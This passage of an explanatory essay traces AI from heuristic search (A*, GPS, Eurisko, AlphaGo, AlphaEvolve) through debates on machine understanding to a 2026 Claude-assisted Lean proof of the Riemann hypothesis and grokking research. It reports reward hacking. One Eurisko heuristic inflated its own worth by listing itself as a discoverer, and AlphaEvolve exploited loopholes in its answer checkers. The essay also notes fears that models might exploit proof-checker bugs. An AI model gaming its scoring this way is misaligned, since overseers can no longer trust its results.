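The program slides the 4 left, which puts the gap in the centre. Apart from undoing that move, it can now slide the 2 down, the 6 left or the 5 up. The first two each move a tile out of place, so *g* is 2, *h* is 3 and *f* is 5. Sliding the 5 up gives *g* = 2, *h* = 1 and *f* = 3, so the program continues from that board and slides the 8 left, which solves the puzzle in three moves. The boards with an *f* of 5 are still on its list, unexplored.

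The saving is small here but grows quickly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* gives averages for 8-puzzles whose shortest solution takes 12 moves. A blind search generated about 3.6 million boards, while a search ordered by *f* generated 73. Most of the blind search's boards were repeats, since only 181,440 boards are reachable.

This method is called A*, and Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published it in 1968. It finds a shortest solution as long as *h* is never higher than the fewest moves still needed. To see why, suppose the program is about to accept a solution of 14 moves when one of 12 exists. Some board on the 12-move path must still be on the list. Its *f* is at most 12, because it adds the moves made to reach the board along that path to an estimate that isn't too high. The program always takes the lowest *f*, so it will explore that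 board before accepting a solution with an *f* of 14.

The distance heuristic meets this condition because each move shifts one tile by one square, so it can't lower *h* by more than 1. The estimate is often too low. For example, two neighbouring tiles in each other's places add only 2 to *h*, but swapping them takes many more moves because they can't slide through each other. In Rapaport's terms, the heuristic exactly solves an easier puzzle, in which tiles can pass over one another.

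Setting *h* to zero everywhere turns A* back into a blind search. Doubling *h* usually makes the search faster, but the solution may be up to twice as long as the shortest one.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

The first well-known test of heuristic search was in logic. In 1956 Newell, Shaw and Simon gave their program, the Logic Theorist, the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It worked backwards, as Pólya had advised. To prove B, it looked for a known statement of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. To prove "A implies C", it looked for a known "A implies B" and tried to prove "B implies C". It used the similarity between formulas to decide which known statements to try. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems, and one of its proofs was shorter than the book's.

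Four years later the logician Hao Wang (not the Pei Wang cited in the first section) published a program that proved all of the book's more than 200 theorems in this part of logic in a few minutes of calculation. Wang had used results from mathematical logic that provide an algorithm for such theorems. If the aim was to prove them, the Logic Theorist was a worse program. According to Newell, its defenders replied that they wanted to find out how people solve such problems. This is a fair reply, but it changes what counts as success. The program then has to reach a proof roughly as a person would, and proving 38 out of 52 theorems is little evidence that it does.

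The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Shaw and Simon began in 1957, was a more direct attempt to model how people solve problems. Its main heuristic was means-ends analysis. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks the most important difference, and looks in a table for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't yet carry out the action, it sets a new goal of making the action possible and repeats the steps.

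In Newell and Simon's illustration, a father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his current situation and his goal is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car won't start. It needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries but doesn't know he needs one, so he reduces that difference by telephoning. He can work all this out without considering everything else he could do with a car or a telephone.

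Newell and Simon compared GPS's steps with those of students who thought aloud while doing logic exercises, and many of the steps matched. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had tried GPS on eleven kinds of task, from puzzles to symbolic integration, an impressive range for the time. But for each task a person had to describe the problem in the right form, list the possible actions and specify which differences mattered, and much of the intelligence may lie in that preparation.

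### Heuristics that change heuristics

A program might find its own heuristics instead of relying on people to supply them. Lenat's AM, finished in 1976, used 243 heuristics to explore mathematics, starting from simple ideas about sets. Lenat presents it in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* as an experiment in learning by discovery. AM changed an existing concept, looked for examples of the result and kept whatever its heuristics rated as interesting. It reached arithmetic and prime numbers this way, but then stopped producing good ideas.

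Lenat thought AM had stalled because its heuristics for sets were not much use in the new fields it uncovered. His next program, Eurisko, therefore stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so that heuristics could work on other heuristics. In an example from Lenat (1983), *EURISKO*, the program applied a heuristic for generalising anything that had often succeeded to a successful rule, changing an "and" in the rule's conditions to "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was no more often useful. Eurisko deleted it, and eventually kept a new heuristic against making that kind of change.

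Eurisko's most famous success was in a science fiction war game, Traveller. Entrants in its national tournament had a trillion credits to design a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters with about ten values each, so there were about 10⁵⁰ possible ships. Lenat supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered it, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and compared the winner with the loser. It then generated rules that would have favoured the winner, tested them in further battles and used the ones that survived to guide the next alterations. After a period of random alterations, it found that more ships, smaller ships and more armour all helped.

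Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty giant ships, each with one huge gun. In a typical exchange, the opponent sank 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost 5 of its own, but the opponent ran out of ships first. Eurisko also had a few unusual ships, including a tiny, very agile one that nobody could hit. It discovered the value of such a ship by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a simulated fleet and the enemy kept missing it. Eurisko won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour.

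Eurisko ran for 1,300 hours, and about every twelve hours Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone. Nobody tested how well Lenat would have done designing a fleet without Eurisko, so the split is only his impression.

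Lenat also acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game rather than principles of naval warfare. For example, under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat thought a lack of common sense had helped the program, because human designers had stuck to what would work at sea. He wrote that its first failure to win might be a sign that it had "arrived".

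A program that can rewrite its own heuristics can also find loopholes in how it rates them. One of Eurisko's new heuristics quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put part of the code where the heuristics couldn't change it.

Eurisko made slower progress outside the game and a project on chip design. In 500 hours on mathematics, it examined a thousand new concepts and classed 200 as interesting. Eleven of these were useful heuristics, but none was a powerful new one for set theory or number theory.

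Lenat came to think that much of AM's success came from the way it represented concepts. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language LISP. The program for "set of sets", for example, checks that something is a set whose members are all sets. If you replace "set" with "list" throughout, you get a program for "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. Mathematics and LISP are so closely related that even fairly blind changes to the code often produced good mathematics. This stopped once the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The code for heuristics often ran to more than a page, and changing it nearly always produced nonsense. Eurisko did better after Lenat broke this code into labelled pieces that averaged three lines rather than sixty.

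In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown asked where the meaning of AM's discoveries lay, and gave representation a crucial role. If they were right, some of what looked like discovery by heuristics came from the people who had designed LISP and fitted the concepts to it. This explains both why AM got started and why it stalled, though Lenat admitted that his account was circular, because he had drawn it from the same runs it was supposed to explain.

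Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that Lenat's program AM had seemed to promise super-intelligent machines by amazingly simple methods, but that no automated super-mathematicians had appeared. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich said AM succeeded in displaying new behaviour but failed methodologically, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to learn why it worked and why it failed. He seems right about the missing experiments, although Lenat put more effort than most into explaining a program that had disappointed him.

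### The heuristic search hypothesis

In the 1976 lecture that set out their physical symbol system hypothesis, Newell and Simon also proposed the heuristic search hypothesis, which says that a symbol system solves problems by generating possible solutions and changing them step by step until one works. On this view, intelligence consists largely in doing this without a combinatorial explosion, so a more intelligent system wastes less of its search.

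The hypothesis explained what early AI programs had in common. Newell recalls that in the early 1960s they seemed to share nothing except complexity, but that by 1965 it was clear the main ones all used heuristic search. The hypothesis also explains how a slow machine, or a slow person, can solve problems with far too many possibilities to check.

Some researchers objected that experts succeed because of what they know rather than how well they search. A doctor who recognises measles, for example, doesn't search through diseases. In the 1970s this view led to expert systems, programs containing many rules taken from specialists. Newell answered that these programs also searched, except when the problems were very easy compared with the knowledge people had put in. He also distinguished searching for a solution from searching memory for knowledge that would help. This is a good answer, but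 it makes the hypothesis almost unfalsifiable, since looking anything up now counts as search.

Its more serious problem was representation. In 1964 McCarthy asked whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and proposed this as a hard problem for machines. Searching through the arrangements is hopeless. But each domino covers one black square and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so it can't be done. Seeing that colour matters solves the problem, but a program that searches arrangements of dominoes will never discover this, however good its heuristics are.

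The programs were also brittle, meaning they failed badly just outside the cases their authors had planned for. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum imagined asking a medical program about a rusty old car and getting a diagnosis of measles. Early AI could prove theorems, but it lacked the common-sense knowledge that cars don't get diseases. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write common sense down by hand. Forty years later it held tens of millions of facts and rules, but it had not become the general system he had hoped for.

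In practice, people wrote the heuristics and representations by hand, though Newell and Simon's hypothesis did not strictly require this. The results suggest that hand-written rules can make a machine very good at one task, but not at a wide range of tasks.

### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeated the same mistake for seventy years. They built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power later overtook those programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion with a massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess.

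Sutton criticized hand-written heuristics, but he did not reject heuristic search. He named search and learning as the two methods that make good use of computing power. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people still build their knowledge into AI systems. For instance, designers chose the structure of the networks that succeeded in vision because they knew that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture.

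AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, learned its heuristics. Go has about 250 legal moves per position, and nobody had managed to write a good rule for judging who is ahead. One neural network suggested promising moves, and another estimated the chance of winning, a rough counterpart of *h*. AlphaGo's search used both to choose which moves to explore. These were heuristics in the ordinary sense, and they could fail. In the game AlphaGo lost, it had rated the chance of a human playing Lee's decisive move at about one in 10,000.

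Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), learned without any human games, which supports Sutton. Its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning about ten games for every one lost. The learned heuristic was therefore strong by itself, but most of the superhuman play depended on searching with it.

More recent systems do this in less tidy domains. AlphaProof, described by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues in *Nature* in November 2025, is a kind of descendant of the Logic Theorist. A network proposes the next step of a mathematical proof and estimates how much work remains, a search explores the most promising steps, and a separate program checks the logic. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though it took up to three days on some and people first had to translate the problems into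 formal language. In 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary prose and within the time limit. This is evidence against the view that hard problems need an explicit search tree, but perhaps not against the view that they need search, since Google said its model had explored several lines of solution in parallel.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is closer to Eurisko. A language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best ones go back to the model to be changed again. It has produced new heuristics, including one for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which Google says recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Lenat had found that a random change to a large program usually breaks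 it. A model that has learned from a great deal of human code suggests much better changes, so AlphaEvolve can work on whole programs without someone first cutting them into three-line pieces.

It still needs a way to score the results. Lenat had listed this among the conditions for automated discovery, saying that the program must be able to carry out or simulate its experiments. But a program can exploit the scoring, as Eurisko did. When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, they found that it was very good at exploiting loopholes in the code that checked its answers.

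## Can a machine be right without understanding?

Newell and Lenat scored their programs by results, such as theorems proved and battles won. From the 1960s on, critics objected that good results don't show that a program understands anything. Only some of their arguments count against defining intelligence by behaviour.

### Skill without rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption that people think by following rules. He argued that a rule is no use until someone judges whether it fits the situation. If that judgement came from a second rule, the second rule would need a third, and so on, so at some point a person must simply see what to do without a rule.

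Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart tested whether a chess master could play well without reasoning through his moves, as they describe in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They had the master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers read to him at about one a second while he played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own, although the adding used up the attention he would have needed to reason through his moves.

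Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, which people can follow deliberately, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a person's body does whether or not the person knows them. Stopping at red lights is a rule of conduct. Kaplan may follow no such rules when he plays fast chess, but his brain still obeys laws of behaviour, and a machine could in principle obey similar ones. AlphaGo later played skilfully using learned heuristics that nobody had written down as rules.

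Dreyfus explained well why hand-written rules were brittle, but his argument is much weaker against machines that learn. It also doesn't count against behavioural definitions, because he was predicting that rule-based programs would behave badly outside narrow domains, and one would test that prediction by observing their behaviour.

### A routine called UNDERSTAND

Drew McDermott's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) criticizes the habits of his fellow AI researchers, including that of naming part of a program after the ability it is supposed to have. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to prove, and may well convince himself as well as his readers. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. He thought the General Problem Solver would have caused less needless excitement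 if it had been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

The obvious reply to McDermott is that programmers need readable names, and that a routine that does whatever understanding requires will still do it if it is called G0034. McDermott could accept this, because he was asking for evidence. His argument doesn't threaten behavioural definitions, since a program's behaviour, unlike its labels, counts as evidence. But the argument does apply to the names of tests. Melanie Mitchell pointed out in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that a high score on a benchmark called General Language Understanding Evaluation doesn't mean that a program understands language in general.

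### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines being locked in a room with a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside send in a Chinese story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying, then ask in Chinese whether the man ate it. The rule book tells Searle which symbols to send back, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the story mentions a hamburger. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

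According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's critics don't think this follows. One computer can imitate another without being able to use the other's files, and perhaps a man could run a second mind without knowing what it knows. If you asked him about the hamburger in English, he would say he had no idea what you meant, but if you asked in Chinese, you would get the right answer. Searle finds the idea of two minds here absurd.

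The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbol for "hamburger" has some connection with hamburgers. Searle answers that anyone who proposes this has conceded that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He adds that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, without knowing that they came from a camera or that his own symbols moved an arm. But this second answer depends on what the man knows, so it works only if Searle's answer to the systems reply does.

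Searle compares a program that simulates thought to one that simulates a rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet. The best response is that a simulated addition gives a real sum. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like rain or addition, and the Chinese room story doesn't settle it. The systems reply seems to show that Searle hasn't proved his conclusion, though it gives no reason to think that the room understands.

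If Searle is right, no behavioural definition of understanding can work, because the room behaves exactly like someone who understands Chinese. But someone who defines *intelligence* by behaviour can accept this and still call the room intelligent, even though it doesn't understand Chinese. Understanding in Searle's sense would then make no difference to a machine's answers, so knowing whether the machine had it would not help predict its behaviour.

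### A table of every conversation

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against behavioural definitions of intelligence. It describes a machine whose programmers have listed every conversation that two people could type in an hour and kept those in which one side's remarks are all sensible. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. It would do as well in the imitation game as its programmers could, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster.

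Unlike Searle, Block accepts that a machine could be intelligent, as long as it processes information in the right way. He objects to defining intelligence by behaviour because that ignores how the machine gets its answers.

The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose the interrogator sends fifteen messages and has a million sensible choices for each. The table then has to cover 10⁹⁰ conversations, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Stuart Shieber, 2014) calculates the longest conversation such a machine could physically handle and concludes that it is too short to count as Turing's test.

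Block had expected this reply. He was asking what the word "intelligence" means, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. He seems right, so behaviour can't be the whole definition. But the reply shows that behaviour can be very good evidence of intelligence. Any real machine that can talk sensibly for an hour must be producing its answers in some more efficient way than looking them up, although we can't tell from the conversation which way.

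### Tests of understanding

If understanding affects what someone can do, we can test for it. People commonly suggest four ways to do this, which can be illustrated with the pupil who divided 4,235 by 7 and got 605.

In *Making Things Happen*, the philosopher James Woodward (2003) holds that a good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. We could ask the pupil what she would have got for 4,242. If she understands division, she can say 606 without starting again, because sharing 7 more among 7 people gives each person 1 more.

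Another test is whether a pupil can adapt a method to a new kind of problem. If seven people share 4 hours and 40 minutes equally, the written method no longer works as she learnt it, because an hour has 60 minutes. A pupil who knows why the method works will convert the total to 280 minutes and divide by seven, which gives each person 40 minutes.

We could also ask the pupil to explain her answer, which is hard even for adults. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people rated their understanding of devices like zips and flush toilets lower after trying to write down how the devices work. But a pupil can learn an explanation by heart, so the examiner has to ask follow-up questions, as Turing's examiner did about the summer's day.

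The fourth suggestion is compression. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin argued that to comprehend something is to compress it, so a theory is worth having only if it is shorter than the facts it explains. For example, a pupil who knows how to divide doesn't need to remember the answer to any particular problem. Block's table does almost no compression, because it stores every reply separately.

None of these four tests is enough by itself. A pocket calculator's division program is short, covers millions of sums and copes with any change to the numbers, but few people would say that it understands division. It can't explain an answer or point out that you should have subtracted. If a system passed all four tests on unfamiliar material, it would be much harder to deny that it understood. Searle could still deny it, since the tests only measure behaviour, but they do distinguish memorising answers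 from being able to work them out.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians faced a real case of a correct answer that nobody could explain. The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which can be divided evenly only by themselves and 1. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are. Up to a million, the formula gives about 78,628 primes, 130 more than the true number of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a claim about where a function called the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

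On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page note but no mathematical paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts the work at over 250,000 pages.

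Volunteers checked the proof within a day. After that check, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, expressed full confidence in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria from a blog post published eight days before the announcement.

The first criterion is that the Lean version of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it. A small slip in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one, but here the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Second, the code has to compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors, and dozens of people reported that it did. Third, the code has to prove that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the proved statement with the one in Mathlib and reported a match.

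The last criterion is that every step is valid. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks this, but AI had recently made people less willing to rely on one kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models got very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and that some people wondered whether a model might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. He had not seen a model do this unless someone told it to. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof through con-leche, the official kernel and several checkers written in other programming languages, and all of them accepted it.

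Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ruled out any leftover "sorry" by finding that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A "sorry" would have shown up as a fourth axiom. The five theorems include a generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader versions that mathematicians also care about.

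So the hypothesis is almost certainly true. The checkers did not establish why it is true, which steps matter, or whether the argument contains a new idea. Before awarding its million-dollar prize for a solution, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December, The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quoted the institute's president as saying that the institute had not decided what to do about a prize whose rules predate AI.

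### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Almost everything known about the division of labour comes from Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and found the right place to try the combination on the real problem. After that, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

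He gives one example. Stepanov had already proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The proof relies on multiplicity, which is how many times over an expression equals zero at a point. For example, (*x* − 2)³ is zero three times over at *x* = 2. You can find the multiplicity of a polynomial's zeros by differentiating it, but it isn't clear what differentiating a whole number would mean. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. They would apply a chain of lifts, each replacing part of what multiplicity contributes to Stepanov's proof. Claude suggested using √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make his colleagues fall out of their chairs.

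He also admits that he has only a limited grasp of some of the mathematics in the proof. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) singles out higher-rank automorphic forms, a general family of symmetric functions. The mathematician Steven Strogatz thought that Alpöge had clearly played a central part, and compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But Brian Conrad of Stanford, in a newspaper report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand.

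The note warrants some caution because Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude and was describing work that had finished only days before. However, his account is not especially flattering to himself, and a full record of his exchanges with Claude could confirm or refute it.

### Do people understand the proof?

In the first weeks they did not. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has done much to promote Lean, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

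Interviewers had been asking mathematicians for about a year and a half how they would feel about a proof of this kind. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises the answers, all given before Alpöge's announcement. Jordan Ellenberg said he would not count a huge Lean proof that nobody could read as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Daniel Litt distinguished a proof that is hard to follow because its author explained it badly from one too complicated to read in a lifetime. He thought many mathematicians would set to work on the badly explained proof, while the other would only make them more confident of something they already believed.

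In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede think that a proof is an argument mathematicians can grasp and share. Because each mathematician could in principle go through the argument alone, they all have a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. A formal proof that a machine can check but nobody can follow doesn't give them this reason. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians have long treated a complete formal proof as the ideal, but they want to replace that ideal.

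A fair reply is that anyone with a computer can run the checkers, so they needn't take Alpöge's word, although they do have to trust software. Chalmers's method also helps here. If both sides stop using the word "proof", they can agree that the hypothesis is true, that the steps are valid and that nobody yet knows why it works. Their remaining disagreement is about what mathematicians should aim for and reward, not about a word or Alpöge's result.

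The mathematician Terence Tao had taken up that remaining question before the announcement. In a lecture that summer, quoted by McBurnett, he argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for digesting proofs. The most valuable part, he thought, comes when a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". But in interviews summarised by HeadTopics, he gives the four-colour theorem as an example of a theorem that, in his view, still has no conceptually clear proof. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, and its 1976 proof relied on a computer to check a very large number of cases.

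Others expect a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis fairly soon. Alpöge's intuition is that his argument will be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, had said before the announcement that researchers could break such a proof into pieces and study them one at a time. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hoped that AI would become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo released a draft guide to the methods within two days of the announcement, according to unwire.hk.

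The size of the code is weaker evidence against them than it looks. Specialists understand the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles found in the 1990s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a lecture, reports that Claude translated a proof of the theorem into Lean in eleven days, using some 14 million lines. A Lean proof has to spell out steps that a mathematician would skip, so 17 million lines could contain an argument that specialists could follow. The difference is that people already knew the outline of the Fermat proof.

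A closer precedent is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that an OpenAI model proved in October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked that proof by 19 October, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, says the proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression of Alpöge's proof was that it is completely different, so experts may take longer to unpack it.

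People may also come to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding Claude's proof. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked without AI for almost twelve years on an entirely different approach. His draft of more than 900 pages came out on the same day. It is incomplete, and he says it isn't fit to submit, but Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, finds it credible.

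### Does Claude understand the proof?

Whether a model understands a proof it produced is a separate question from whether people understand that proof. A student may fail to follow a lecture that the lecturer understands well, and mathematicians may write a clear account of a proof even though the model that produced it understands nothing.

Lean's kernel is about as close to Searle's room as anything in daily use. It checks every step of the proof by matching symbols against rules, and it gets the right answer. It can't explain what a prime number is for, predict what would happen if a definition changed, or identify which of the 17 million lines contain the main idea. Hardly anyone would say that it understands the proof. Searle would say that Claude doesn't understand it either, because Claude is also a program running on a computer.

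The testable accounts of understanding distinguish it from being right. If Alpöge's description is right, Claude took an idea from a simple setting and made it work in a much harder one, which is an impressive kind of transfer. The choice of √*X* also looks like a reasoned guess about how the argument had to go. But this is one example, and an enthusiastic collaborator picked it because it was striking. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many other suggestions failed. A model that can try many ideas and use Lean to reject the bad ones needs less insight per idea than one that has to be right the first time.

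The length of the proof doesn't settle much either. On the compression account, someone who understood it well should be able to give a much shorter version, and Alpöge didn't release one. But he chose to publish the Lean code first and explain it later, so he may just not have had time to write one.

Mathematicians could find out more by giving Claude an oral examination. They could ask it where the argument fails if the chain of theta lifts is half as long, which of the broader L-functions the method should cover, and what a ten-page summary would have to include. They could check many of the answers in Lean. The questions would need to be new, and the examiners would have to stop Claude from running the altered proof through a checker before it replied. The accounts published in the first two weeks do not describe any such examination.

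## What happens when a neural network groks?

An oral examination tests understanding from the outside. If a network is small enough, researchers can also look inside it and work out how it gets its answers. They have done this most thoroughly with networks that grok.

### The original experiment

Power and colleagues trained networks to fill in the blanks of a table. In the best-known run, they showed the network half of the entries in the clock-arithmetic division table. It got nearly all of those right within 1,000 training steps, each a round of small adjustments to its weights (its adjustable numbers). On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and its accuracy came close to 100 per cent only near step 1,000,000.

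Between about step 100 and step 100,000, the network's loss on unseen entries went up. Loss is a measure of error that also depends on how confident the network is in each answer. By that measure the network was getting worse, and many engineers would have stopped training it.

The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes after 4, so it could learn how the numbers were related only from the entries it saw.

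When the network was trained on a large share of the table, its accuracy on training entries and unseen entries rose more or less together. The delay grew quickly as that share shrank. In a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of entries used for training, removing another 1 per cent of the data made the typical wait for generalisation 40 to 50 per cent longer. On some tables, such as the one for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the entries.

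### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add in clock arithmetic with 113 numbers, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It grokked after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). It had learned to place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and to add them by adding their angles.

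We can do this by hand for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the numbers start again at 0 after 6. Ordinary addition gives 9, and 9 − 7 = 2, so the answer should be 2.

With seven numbers on the circle, each step is an angle *w* of 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is therefore a rotation of 5*w* (257.1°), and 4 is a rotation of 4*w* (205.7°). The network stores each rotation as a cosine and a sine:

- cos 5*w* = −0.223 and sin 5*w* = −0.975
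- cos 4*w* = −0.901 and sin 4*w* = −0.434

It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(5*w* + 4*w*) = cos 5*w* cos 4*w* − sin 5*w* sin 4*w* = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223
- sin(5*w* + 4*w*) = sin 5*w* cos 4*w* + cos 5*w* sin 4*w* = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is 2*w*. The two rotations together go once round the circle and stop at 2.

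The network still has to turn this position into an answer. It gives every candidate *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which amounts to rotating back by *c* and checking how close that gets to the starting point. If *c* is right, the angle left over is zero or a whole number of turns, and the cosine has its highest possible value, 1. The second column of this table gives the scores for 5 + 4:

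| Candidate *c* | Step of *w* | Step of 2*w* | Step of 3*w* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

On the first circle, 2 scores highest, but 1 and 3 are close. The other columns repeat the calculation on circles where neighbouring numbers are two or three steps apart. The right answer, 2, scores highest on all three circles, while the other numbers' scores vary from circle to circle, so 2 has by far the highest total.

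The real network did this with five circles out of a possible 56. The evidence for this is unusually good for a claim about how a neural network works. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five from the network's outputs, the loss rose sharply, whereas removing nearly everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. A weighted sum of the five cosine formulas also accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

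### Gradual change beneath a sudden jump

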